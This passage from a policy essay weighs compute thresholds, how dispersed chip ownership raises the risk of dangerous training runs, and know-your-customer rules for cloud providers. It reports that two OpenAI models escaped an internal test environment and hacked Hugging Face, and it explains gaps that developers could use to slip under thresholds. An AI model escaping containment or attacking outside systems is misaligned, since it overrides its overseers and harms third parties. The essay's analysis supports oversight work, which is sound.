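| 40 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 63% |

The columns move in opposite directions because the ruler has to win over most owners, whereas a dangerous run can happen if only the most reckless owner chooses to do it. Bostrom and colleagues make a related point about Condorcet's jury theorem, which states that a large group's average judgment tends to be right if its members are right more often than not and make independent errors. They point out that the group's highest estimate, unlike its average, moves further from the truth as the group grows.

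Forty owners looks like a good compromise with these numbers, but that depends on q. If q were 1%, forty owners would bring a 33% chance of a dangerous run. If q were one in 100,000, a thousand owners would bring only a 1% chance. The result also depends on the period q covers. If q is 0.1% per year, ten owners would bring an almost 10% chance over ten years.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, q depends on how bad the action is compared with people's typical error in judging it. If the harm equals one standard deviation of that error, each person has a 16% chance of thinking the action good, and the chance that at least one of four people goes ahead is about 50%. A q of 0.1% corresponds to a harm about three times as large. So the formula is most worrying for runs whose danger is hard to see in advance. The model leaves out greed and malice, which would raise q.

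### When owners are not independent or equal

The formula assumes that each owner decides independently. In practice, owners read the same research, hire from the same pool of experts and can ask each other for advice. If they all made exactly the same judgment, the chance of a dangerous run would be q regardless of the number of owners, but whenever one owner was wrong, all of them would be.

Owners can also learn from each other's restraint. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the agents in the original model don't take the behavior of others into account. An owner who sees that 39 capable institutions have declined to train a certain model has good reason to reconsider. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar recommendation. In one version of their model, a lone agent should act whenever the estimated value is above zero. With two agents, each should wait until the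 estimate is at least 0.54 times the typical error, and with four, until it at least equals the typical error. But this works only if owners know how many others could have acted, and it doesn't restrain anyone who ignores the advice.

A vote among the owners would also help, because the middle estimate would then decide instead of the highest. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The pause ended in February 1975, when they settled on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar. Forty institutions could do something similar, but a million households could not. The owners would need to avoid requiring a unanimous vote, since a single member could then block a necessary shutdown. If each of forty members had an independent 5% chance of refusing, the shutdown would fail 87% of the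 time.

Owners are also unlikely to be equally capable. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest data-center companies to stay ahead even if decentralized training improves, since they can adopt any method that works and can better afford the fast memory that makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. A new danger would then usually appear first among a few leaders, while N was still small. The rest would reach it later, perhaps after people had time to prepare. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized AI stays well behind and good defenses exist. Whether that holds depends on how long the gap lasts and whether the leaders warn others about the dangers they find.

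The formula assumes that each owner has enough compute to act alone. With a thousand owners and a q of 0.1%, the probability of finding enough willing owners is 63% if a dangerous run needs the chips of only one, 26% if it needs two, and about one in nine million if it needs ten. Limiting the size of each holding can therefore reduce the risk far more than limiting the number of owners. These estimates are too optimistic in assuming that owners decide independently, because willing owners recruit others, although recruiting also makes the plan harder to keep secret.

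Limiting how much compute each institution owns has a political drawback. An institution with too few chips to train a dangerous model also has too few to train a rival to the ruler's best model. It can still run published models and refuse to lend its hardware. Whether that is enough of a check on the ruler depends on how much an advantage in intelligence is worth, which Drago and Laine leave open.

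History offers some support for people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this concession as evidence against the whole argument. Bostrom and colleagues say that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra recklessness did them good. The historical record is a poor guide to catastrophic risks in any case, because nobody would be left to record a mistake that killed everyone.

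### Which mistake is easier to undo

Governments could err by letting chips spread too widely to track or by letting control of them become too concentrated to challenge. Barnett rates 15 developments by how hard they would be to reverse, and lists losing the ability to track existing chips among the difficult ones. Chips in a few hidden facilities could be found with enough political will, but widespread distribution might be effectively permanent. Barnett rates the influence of AI companies as reversible.

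People who favor dispersal would object to that last rating. Kulveit and colleagues describe an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence. In the past, even brutal systems relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. A state that no longer needed workers or soldiers would not have that limit, and its citizens could no longer turn to revolution as a last resort.

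The two sides are partly talking about different things. Barnett's category covers lobbying and propaganda against regulation, which voters or lawmakers can resist, but not a company or ruler that has already taken over the state. Lobbying and propaganda could, however, lead to such a takeover. Barnett also expects company influence to worsen the effects of society's dependence on AI, and rates that dependence as difficult to reverse.

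A hidden stock of chips matters less as the world total grows. If the total kept tripling each year, chips that made up 10% of it today would make up about 1% in two years, and an authority that tracked every new sale would slowly regain most of its coverage. But the old chips would still exist, and they could do more as training methods improved. Entrenched power does not fade in the same way, because a ruler can keep buying new chips.

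Neither mistake would come with a clear warning. According to Barnett, nobody knows how much spread is too much, so governments should act early to keep their options open. Kulveit and colleagues think that rapid growth and apparent prosperity could hide a loss of human influence until late in the process. Both arguments favor starting with a few dozen independent owners rather than a million, because a society can add owners later if a few dozen prove too easy to control, but could not easily go back from a million.

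### Oversight as a source of power

A system that can find and stop every large training run would be useful to a tyrant. Barnett recommends that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent through the cloud, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centers while many people used it. Renting would not give people the "owned rather than borrowed power" that Drago and Laine want. Concentrating the chips would make them easier to inspect, but also easier for a ruler to seize. A ruler could also use a list of owners to decide whom to threaten.

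Drago and Laine think the most likely route to the outcome they fear is locking down the leading AI companies for safety. They compare this to Soviet communism, whose founders promised that a temporary dictatorship would give way to a society without a state. Instead, Stalin took over the dictatorship and the state remained. They also cite the historian Robert Higgs, who argued that governments gain powers in a crisis and keep them afterwards.

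Buterin adds that the people at the center can cause the disaster themselves. He writes that government-funded virus research may have started the Covid-19 pandemic. He considers militaries the most likely source of a catastrophe from superintelligent AI, and expects any safety law to exempt them by default. If he is right, a government could track every private chip in the country and still miss the most dangerous training run, because a military was running it.

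This objection is stronger the more power the overseer has. Drago and Laine criticize, among other things, a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI for a global body that would decide who may train any model above 1 billion parameters, a tenth of the size of INTELLECT-1. A body that knew where forty large clusters were and could inspect them would have much less power. Its powers could also be divided so that no government could use them alone. Even Buterin, who worries a lot about central control, would accept a way to pause industrial-scale AI hardware worldwide if several international bodies had to agree and consumer devices were exempt.

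Advocates also argue that wide access to AI makes disasters less harmful. Drago and Laine think a rogue AI would have more difficulty taking over a world in which many others had capable systems of their own. They admit that this fails if an AI can improve itself extremely fast, in which case the priority is to prevent anyone from creating one. The argument also works better for some threats than for others. If attackers use AI to find flaws in software, thousands of defenders can use AI to find and fix the same flaws. But a new biological virus could spread long before AI helped contain it, even if a million computers were working on the problem.

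Drago and Laine's proposed defenses against pandemics include screening orders for synthetic DNA, testing wastewater for new diseases and cleaning indoor air with ultraviolet light. They want large government programs for these, modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines. None of this requires chips to have many owners. Defenders who do need a lot of computing power could rent it, as long as neither the company they rent from nor a government behind it has a reason to cut them off.

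## Compute thresholds when there are many developers and owners

A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model, regardless of who owns the chips, so a company that sold its chips to investors and rented them back would keep the same legal duties. Spreading chips across many owners does make it harder to notice a developer who doesn't report a training run, and harder to identify the developer when many contributors share a run. Thresholds also become less effective over time, whoever owns the chips, because better methods keep lowering the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

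### What each law counts

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* compares laws with compute thresholds in three American states and the European Union.

| Law | Line | Does later training count? | Revenue test | Who has the duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Yes | None | The provider, who develops the model or has it developed and offers it in the EU |
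| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Yes, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | More than $500 million a year, for the strictest duties | The person who trained the model or started its training |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 FLOP | Not mentioned | None | Companies developing such a model or planning to |

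EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, but the provider can try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will.

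SB 53 requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents to the state. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and only they face the law's civil penalties. Affiliated companies' revenue counts toward the $500 million, so a large company can't avoid these extra requirements by moving the run to a subsidiary.

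New York's law originally had a $100 million floor on the cost of the computation, and it covered distilled models, which a developer trains on the outputs of a larger model. In March 2026 the state dropped both provisions and adopted California's language. A fixed dollar floor exempts larger runs as computing gets cheaper. At an assumed $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, but if the price halved, the same run would cost $70 million and fall below the floor.

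The Biden administration introduced the 10^26 FLOP threshold in its 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and 29 H100s could reach that in 100 days.

Under all these laws, a developer gains nothing by dividing a run among several owners or cloud companies. Each cloud company might see only an ordinary customer, but the developer still has to count the compute for the whole run. Dividing the work between successive developers is more likely to avoid the rules. If one lab trains a model with 6×10^25 FLOP and publishes it, and a second lab continues the training with another 6×10^25, the finished model has taken 1.2×10^26 FLOP. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, and neither lab has used 10^26 FLOP.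 On that reading, neither lab would be a frontier developer, even though the finished model would be a frontier model.

European Commission guidance covers this case better. Anyone who modifies a model using more than a third of the compute that went into the original counts as the provider of the new version. The second lab clearly meets that test. A longer chain of owners could still avoid this rule. If a model starts at 5×10^24 FLOP and ten owners in turn each add 20% to the total, it ends at about 3.1×10^25, three times the EU's threshold, without any owner adding a third to the model they received. The last owner would need about 1,500 H100s for 100 days. Such a chain would be hard to hide, though, because each owner has to pass the model to the next.

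### A collective with no revenue

Suppose that 1,000 small labs and volunteers in several countries each lend 29 H100s for 100 days. Together they train a model with just over the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and give it away. The group has no company and no income. INTELLECT-1 used about 1/1,700 as much compute, so this is still hypothetical.

The collective's training run would exceed the EU's compute threshold tenfold. Giving the model away would not exempt the collective, because the AI Act's definition of a provider includes those who charge nothing, and its exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidance, the provider of a consortium's model is usually the coordinator but can be the consortium itself. If one lab had recruited the members and run the server that synchronized their work, the Commission would probably hold that lab responsible.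 The lab would have to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, just as Google would, though security against theft matters little for a model that anyone can download.

California would also have a developer to contact if one lab had started the run. But with no revenue, that lab would be in the lighter tier. It would have to publish basic information and report serious incidents, without needing a plan for catastrophic risks or facing the civil penalties. Contributors' revenue would count only if they were affiliates, which requires control or common ownership. A company that earned billions could therefore lend the collective a third of its chips without moving it into the stricter tier.

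If no single person or organization had started the run, California would find it harder to apply its law. Each of the thousand contributors would have used about 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold, so the state would have to argue that together they were one developer. New York and Illinois use the same wording, so the result should be the same there. The original version of New York's law would probably have applied in full, because the computation would cost more than $100 million at the price assumed above. Biden's order applied to companies, so it was unclear whether it covered an unincorporated group.

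The gap in the law is therefore fairly narrow. Only a run without any organizer would leave no obvious developer, and every large collective run so far has had an organizer: Prime Intellect for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant AI for Covenant-72B. Legislators could narrow the gap further by requiring participants in a joint run to name a responsible developer before they start. The revenue test creates a bigger gap, since it exempts even a well-organized collective from most of SB 53's requirements.

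### Developers who stay silent

All these duties begin with the developer's own count of the compute it used. An authority can check a large company fairly easily, because it knows that the company exists, sells AI products and employs hundreds of researchers. A group of ten people with a rented cluster might have no product and no public accounts. As more groups get enough chips to cross a threshold, an authority can rely less on already knowing who they are.

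Outsiders often misjudge training compute, even for the best-known companies. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people outside the company had generally overestimated the compute behind its Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Laboratories usually keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), had guessed that one series of Claude models took about 3×10^26 operations. After Anthropic's statement, he roughly halved his estimate of the number of chips involved. If careful observers cannot tell whether a famous model exceeds California's threshold, they are unlikely to be able to tell for a model they have never heard of.

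Operation counts also vary with the number format used in training. Nesov's estimates depend on whether Anthropic trained with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Older chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4. The laws count each operation equally, so a developer near a threshold could stay below it by training with 16-bit numbers, which takes fewer operations for the same work.

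Public knowledge of AI incidents can depend on voluntary disclosure. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident triggered no duty under SB 53 and that the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

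People disagree about why SB 53 did not apply. According to IT之家, McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on the 10^26 compute line. OpenAI's proposed remedy addresses a different gap by extending the law to models still in training or evaluation. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the hack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident. SB 53 mostly limits reportable incidents to events involving death, injury or catastrophic harm. If OpenAI and the state are right, a lower compute line would not have made the incident reportable.

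### When dangerous models need less compute

A compute threshold can only filter out dangerous models if they take a lot of compute to train. Anthropic has given some of the strongest evidence against setting the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than that to train, and many took considerably less. Some of the models below 10^26 FLOP advanced the state of the art. The totals include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from McCandlish that backslashN cites, so they don't leave out later stages of training.

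Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarizes Kaplan's explanation that training compute is no longer a sufficient guide to capability because algorithms have improved so quickly. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate further as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms.

A company like Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, and has to have a plan, if any of its models exceeds 10^26 FLOP, even though its smaller models escape some of the rules. Nesov points out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more than that. But a small developer whose only model took 8×10^25 FLOP would have no duties under SB 53, even if the model were as capable as the Claude models just below the threshold.

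The effect of better methods on the number of capable owners is easy to calculate. If a run now needs N₀ chips and the compute it requires falls by a factor of g each year, the number of chips it needs after t years is:

N(t) = N₀ / g^t

Barnett collects estimates of g that range from 3 to 60. If g is 3, then three years from now a 100-day run on about 1,070 H100s (29,000 / 3³) would produce a model as capable as a 100-day run on 29,000 H100s produces today.

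This makes more owners capable of the run even if nobody buys or sells a chip. The increase depends on how many owners have smaller holdings. Suppose 40 owners have at least 29,000 chips each, and the number of owners above any given size is inversely proportional to that size, so 120 owners have at least a third that many chips each. Real holdings may follow a different pattern, but this one is common for the sizes of cities and companies.

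| Years from now | Compute needed | H100s for 100 days | Owners with enough chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 |
| 1 | 3.3×10^25 FLOP | 9,700 | 120 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 360 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^24 FLOP | 1,070 | 1,080 |
| 4 | 1.2×10^24 FLOP | 360 | 3,240 |

Within three years, then, the number of capable owners would grow from forty to about a thousand. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of starting a dangerous run, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one does so would rise from 4% to 66%. A society that deliberately limited itself to a few dozen large owners would therefore soon have many more possible developers. The compute needed for the run would also have fallen below both legal thresholds.

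Small owners may catch up more slowly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones, and some make small runs worse. In his illustration, which uses invented numbers, one technique makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient. If a company measures its rate of progress on very large runs, dividing by that rate each year will overstate how far a small owner can shrink the run. The estimate of 1,070 chips is therefore probably too low if it uses a rate measured at the leading companies.

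Small owners also need to know the training methods. The leading companies keep many of theirs secret, and finding new ones takes far more compute than a single training run because researchers have to try many ideas that fail. McCandlish still considers compute an important basis for AI research. In 2029, an owner with 1,070 chips might be able to use a published method that it could not have discovered itself. Secrecy therefore has some value for safety, but it also favors the largest companies, which is what advocates of dispersal want to avoid.

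In the LessWrong thread, backslashN describes a proposal called Plan A, which would publish advances in algorithms openly and monitor every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. The less compute a dangerous run needs, the more clusters must be monitored, and backslashN fears that unmonitored ones may already be large enough. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

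Nesov is less alarmed because he thinks what matters is how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3×10^26 FLOP, and that repeating it with methods developed since then would still take a third of that, or 10^26 FLOP. These are guesses about confidential numbers, but he is right that the average new model may need much less compute than the first one with a truly dangerous ability. How well a threshold works depends on how soon others can repeat that first model with far less.

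### The dispute over a lower line

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers' models, according to IT之家. McCandlish thinks this could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds.

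David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the change. In October he wrote that a bill Anthropic had drafted for Congress would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he argued that small companies would struggle with costs that richer competitors could easily absorb, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

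Kaplan's disclosure a few days later weakened the comparison with 10^27. If some models that advanced the state of the art took less than 10^26 FLOP, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold of 10^25. Sacks has a stronger argument about small companies. At $2 an hour per H100, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which many startups can raise. As chips get cheaper, more startups will exceed the threshold without getting any closer to the leading companies.

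How much this matters depends on what happens to a company above the line. If the lower line applied only to large developers, as IT之家 describes Anthropic's recommendation, a startup would not face the duties until it grew. That may be why Sacks wrote "eventually". The draft's most drastic power, letting the government block a model, would also require that the model threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). But audits and legal advice cost money, and heavy duties at 10^25 could push small developers to join large companies, leaving fewer independent ones.

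Forecasts suggest that even the higher threshold will soon cover many models. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The first model to pass that threshold was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would also cover every model between the two. An agency could probably read every notice for 200 models, but it could not examine every model closely.

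Lowering the threshold would also help for only a limited time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a tenfold reduction in the threshold offsets about two years of progress. At the fastest rate Barnett cites, it offsets seven months. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover more harmless models trained by less efficient developers. In the EU, the Commission can amend the thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

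### Tests, training loss and company size

Alternatives to counting compute measure danger more directly, but most of them apply later or depend more on knowing who the developers are.

The most direct alternative to a compute threshold is to test what a model can do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would cover efficient models trained with very little compute, as well as distilled models, which inherit much of a larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost and which New York no longer covers separately.

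The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which could exclude dangerous models trained by small developers. Suppose a model released today could help someone make a biological weapon, and a small lab trains an equally capable model in 2029. By then, the lab's model may be too far behind the best models to meet the definition, although the weapon would be just as deadly. A fixed list of dangerous abilities would avoid this problem, and regulators could remove an ability once defenses had made it harmless.

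Testing works well for groups that publish their models, because an authority can download and test a published model without anyone's permission, but by then everyone else can download it too. For an unpublished model, the authority has to know that the model exists and needs the developer's cooperation. Testing also takes expert time. An authority might manage forty developers with a few models each, but with a thousand developers it would need some way to choose which models to test.

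Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes placing evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees. Anthropic, which he runs, has already begun doing so. Evaluators who can watch training do not have to wait for a finished model. But this is a labor-intensive arrangement for companies with offices and thousands of staff. It is hard to imagine placing evaluators in a thousand small labs, and a collective that meets only online would have no office to put them in.

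OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a FLOP limit, a loss limit does not become outdated when training gets more efficient, because it still applies to a model that reaches that loss with a tenth of the compute.

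Kaplan objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The comparison is imperfect because the companies measure loss on different data and ran the capability tests under different conditions. It still shows how a developer could keep its loss above an agreed limit and make the model much more capable afterwards. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone would encourage this and create new safety risks.

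That gap would be even wider for small developers, who can download a published model and spend all their compute on reinforcement learning instead of pretraining. The proposal also depends on companies making voluntary commitments and sharing data they usually keep secret. A handful of companies might do that if each could see that the others were complying, but it would be much harder with a thousand developers, and the most worrying ones would not sign up.

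A third approach regulates companies by their size. SB 53's revenue test does this only partly, because revenue matters only once a developer has passed the compute threshold. A test based on company size alone would have kept Anthropic under the rules however efficiently it trained its models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes choosing which companies to cover as one of the main decisions in implementing SB 53. The law's basic method is to let companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and then have public bodies check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favors starting with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

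Revenue is a poor measure of who could build a dangerous model. A startup that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing would count as small, while a private university with a profitable hospital could count as large. Spending on AI research, or total compute used in a year, would be a better measure. Either would still miss a collective whose members each spend little or use little compute, and any size test would miss small groups that can build a dangerous model because algorithms have improved.

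California may drop the size limit. In November 2026 a state report recommended standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such rules would cover small companies that fall below today's thresholds, but they would also give the state far more developers to supervise and strengthen Sacks's objection about costs.

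A low threshold that required only a short notice would avoid much of that burden. Developers whose training runs exceed, say, 10^24 FLOP could state who they are, what they plan to train and which published model they are starting from. The authority could then test the models that seemed most worrying and impose expensive duties only on the developers of those that failed. This threshold would cover each of the fifty institutions with 580 chips and most serious startups. It would also catch many chains of developers, because each notice would identify the previous model. With a thousand developers, the authority could process the notices much as a tax office processes returns. It would have to use cloud providers or trace chips to find developers who sent no notice.

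## Know-your-customer rules when there are many providers or none

A developer that sends no notice still needs chips. If it rents them, its provider's records could reveal it under a know-your-customer (KYC) rule. Such a rule is less effective when providers are too small to notice a large training run, and it doesn't help when developers own their chips, because there is no provider to keep records.

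### Whom providers would check and what they would report

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a scheme for the United States in which providers would investigate only customers whose total use approached the compute needed to train a leading model. In 2023, leading models included OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train, and only a handful of customers used that much compute.

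Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so a provider can convert a customer's chip-hours into operations. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the provider has not finished its checks when the customer reaches the threshold, it would cut off access. The provider would usually know much earlier that a customer was likely to reach the threshold, because an order for thousands of connected chips goes through a sales team.

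The customer would hand over its registration documents, list its directors and name its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would record each owner's nationality, home address and identity number and check these against government registers. It would also ask what the computing power is for and whether the customer is renting any of it to others. It would then watch for changes, such as a customer appearing to train a model on chips it ordered for running one.

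The provider would keep most of this information and would report only on customers who fit a high-risk profile, to a new unit in the US Commerce Department. These customers include companies on sanctions lists, companies with unexplained funding or strong ties to a country of concern, and anyone asking for much more compute than the leading models use. The department could then order the provider to pause or end the service.

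The threshold in this scheme applies to a customer's total compute use, not to a single training run. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final run, because developers also run experiments. Some customers would therefore be checked even though none of their training runs exceeds the threshold, which is a tolerable error for a filter.

### Four roles for a provider

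Heim and colleagues want providers to do more than check identities, and they describe four roles. As a *securer*, a provider protects its customers' models from theft with guards, firewalls and up-to-date software. This stops most opportunistic thieves if the customer is careful too, but probably not hackers working for a government. As a *record keeper*, it saves details of who used which chips and when, so that investigators can trace a harmful model to its developer. As a *verifier*, it checks customers' claims against what their chips are doing, such as a claim to be training several small models rather than one large one. As an *enforcer*, it slows, suspends or refuses service.

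Some of these roles would be easier for small providers than others. A company with 290 chips can keep records and close an account as easily as Microsoft can, although the customer may then go to a competitor. Security and verification would be harder, because doing them well takes specialist staff.

A provider's billing data give only an upper limit on how much computation a customer performed. For example, a customer could rent 10,000 H100s for 50 days at $2 an hour each, or about $24 million in total, and perform about 1.7×10^25 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. The bill does not show whether the customer used all of that computation on one model or divided it among twenty.

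Power use and network traffic help distinguish large training runs from other work. In a large pre-training run, thousands of chips work at a steady rate, exchange data with each other in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet, whereas chips that answer users' questions communicate with the outside all the time. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that they often already collect such data to improve their service.

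Software can also classify workloads automatically. In one test on data from more than 3,000 workloads, it distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that real customers' workloads would be harder to classify, because researchers in such tests mostly ran the workloads themselves on a few types of hardware. Reinforcement learning also includes a stage where the model generates answers, which could look much like serving users.

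A provider can't learn from any of this whether the developer tested its model for dangerous abilities. Confidential computing might eventually let developers prove that they did without showing their code, but Heim and colleagues say nobody has fully tested this in commercial use.

### American rules for foreign customers

American measures so far deal with foreign customers, mainly to keep computing power away from hostile states and hackers. The table compares them with Egan and Heim's scheme.

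| Measure | Customers it covers | Scale | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | All, foreign and domestic | Compute of a leading model | Verify identities, report high-risk customers | Academic proposal |
| Commerce Department rule, 2024 | Foreign | Any for identity checks; large models for training reports | Verify identities, report training | Proposed, not final by March 2025 |
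| House bill, January 2026 | Foreign | Any | Verify identities, alert security agencies | Draft |
| Export rule, November 2026 | Companies based in China, Macau and other listed countries, or with a parent there | About 750 H100s | Obtain a license for the chips | In force |

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would require American cloud companies to verify every foreign customer, even one on a free trial, and keep the records for two years after the account closes. If a provider learned that a foreign customer was training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks, it would have 15 days to report the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations and the dates of the run. The department left the definition of a large model to later guidance. The proposal was not final by March 2025, and President Trump had by then revoked Executive Order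 14110, one of the two orders it was based on.

A draft bill by Representative Josh Gottheimer (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would order the department to issue KYC rules within 180 days, which suggests that none were in force in January 2026. The bill's title mentions AI training, but its text sets no compute threshold and does not require reports of training runs. Providers would have to verify their foreign customers and alert intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency to any with links to certain foreign entities.

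The measure that did take effect works through export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

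The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that gap on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to an overseas data center that supplies significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another country under an American arms embargo, or Macau. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

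"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips could perform 2.6×10^24 FLOP in 100 days, a quarter of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so a company can't avoid the rule by spreading the chips over several linked sites. Companies already serving such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

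To comply, an operator must know who its customers are and who owns them, so the rule creates a KYC duty in practice. But the rule is meant to keep restricted companies from getting around chip controls through third countries, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains. An American or French company could rent 29,000 chips in the same data center for a dangerous training run without triggering it.

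The 2024 proposal has the same limit. None of the duties apply once a provider establishes that a customer and all its beneficial owners are American. Yet the five developers that used the most chips at the end of 2025 all belong to American companies. Checks on foreigners may slow a rival country, but a government that wants to know about every dangerous run has to check its own citizens too. Egan and Heim think this would probably require new legal authority, at least for companies that train on their own chips.

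### A few large clouds

If many investors own the chips but a few large clouds operate them, KYC remains almost as effective. The cloud still signs the contract, measures the use and can shut the chips off. Compliance would also cost these companies little, because they already employ lawyers and security staff and would have few customers above a high threshold.

A bigger problem is that some providers are not independent of the AI developers they would report on. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, but Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have large sites of their own and would be reporting on themselves. Even a separate provider may have a stake in its customer, as Amazon does in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues think such partnerships create unusually strong incentives for false reporting. They suggest spot checks, whistleblower protections and perhaps licenses for providers.

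Some dispersal of compute could improve know-your-customer checks. A cloud company has less reason to overlook a developer's violation if it owns no part of the developer and has other customers to replace it. A regulator could easily supervise ten or twenty such companies.

### Thousands of small providers

If all the computing power outside the five largest owners at the end of 2025 had been split among providers with 290 chips each, there would have been about 20,000 providers. An agency that inspected 200 a year would need 100 years to visit them all.

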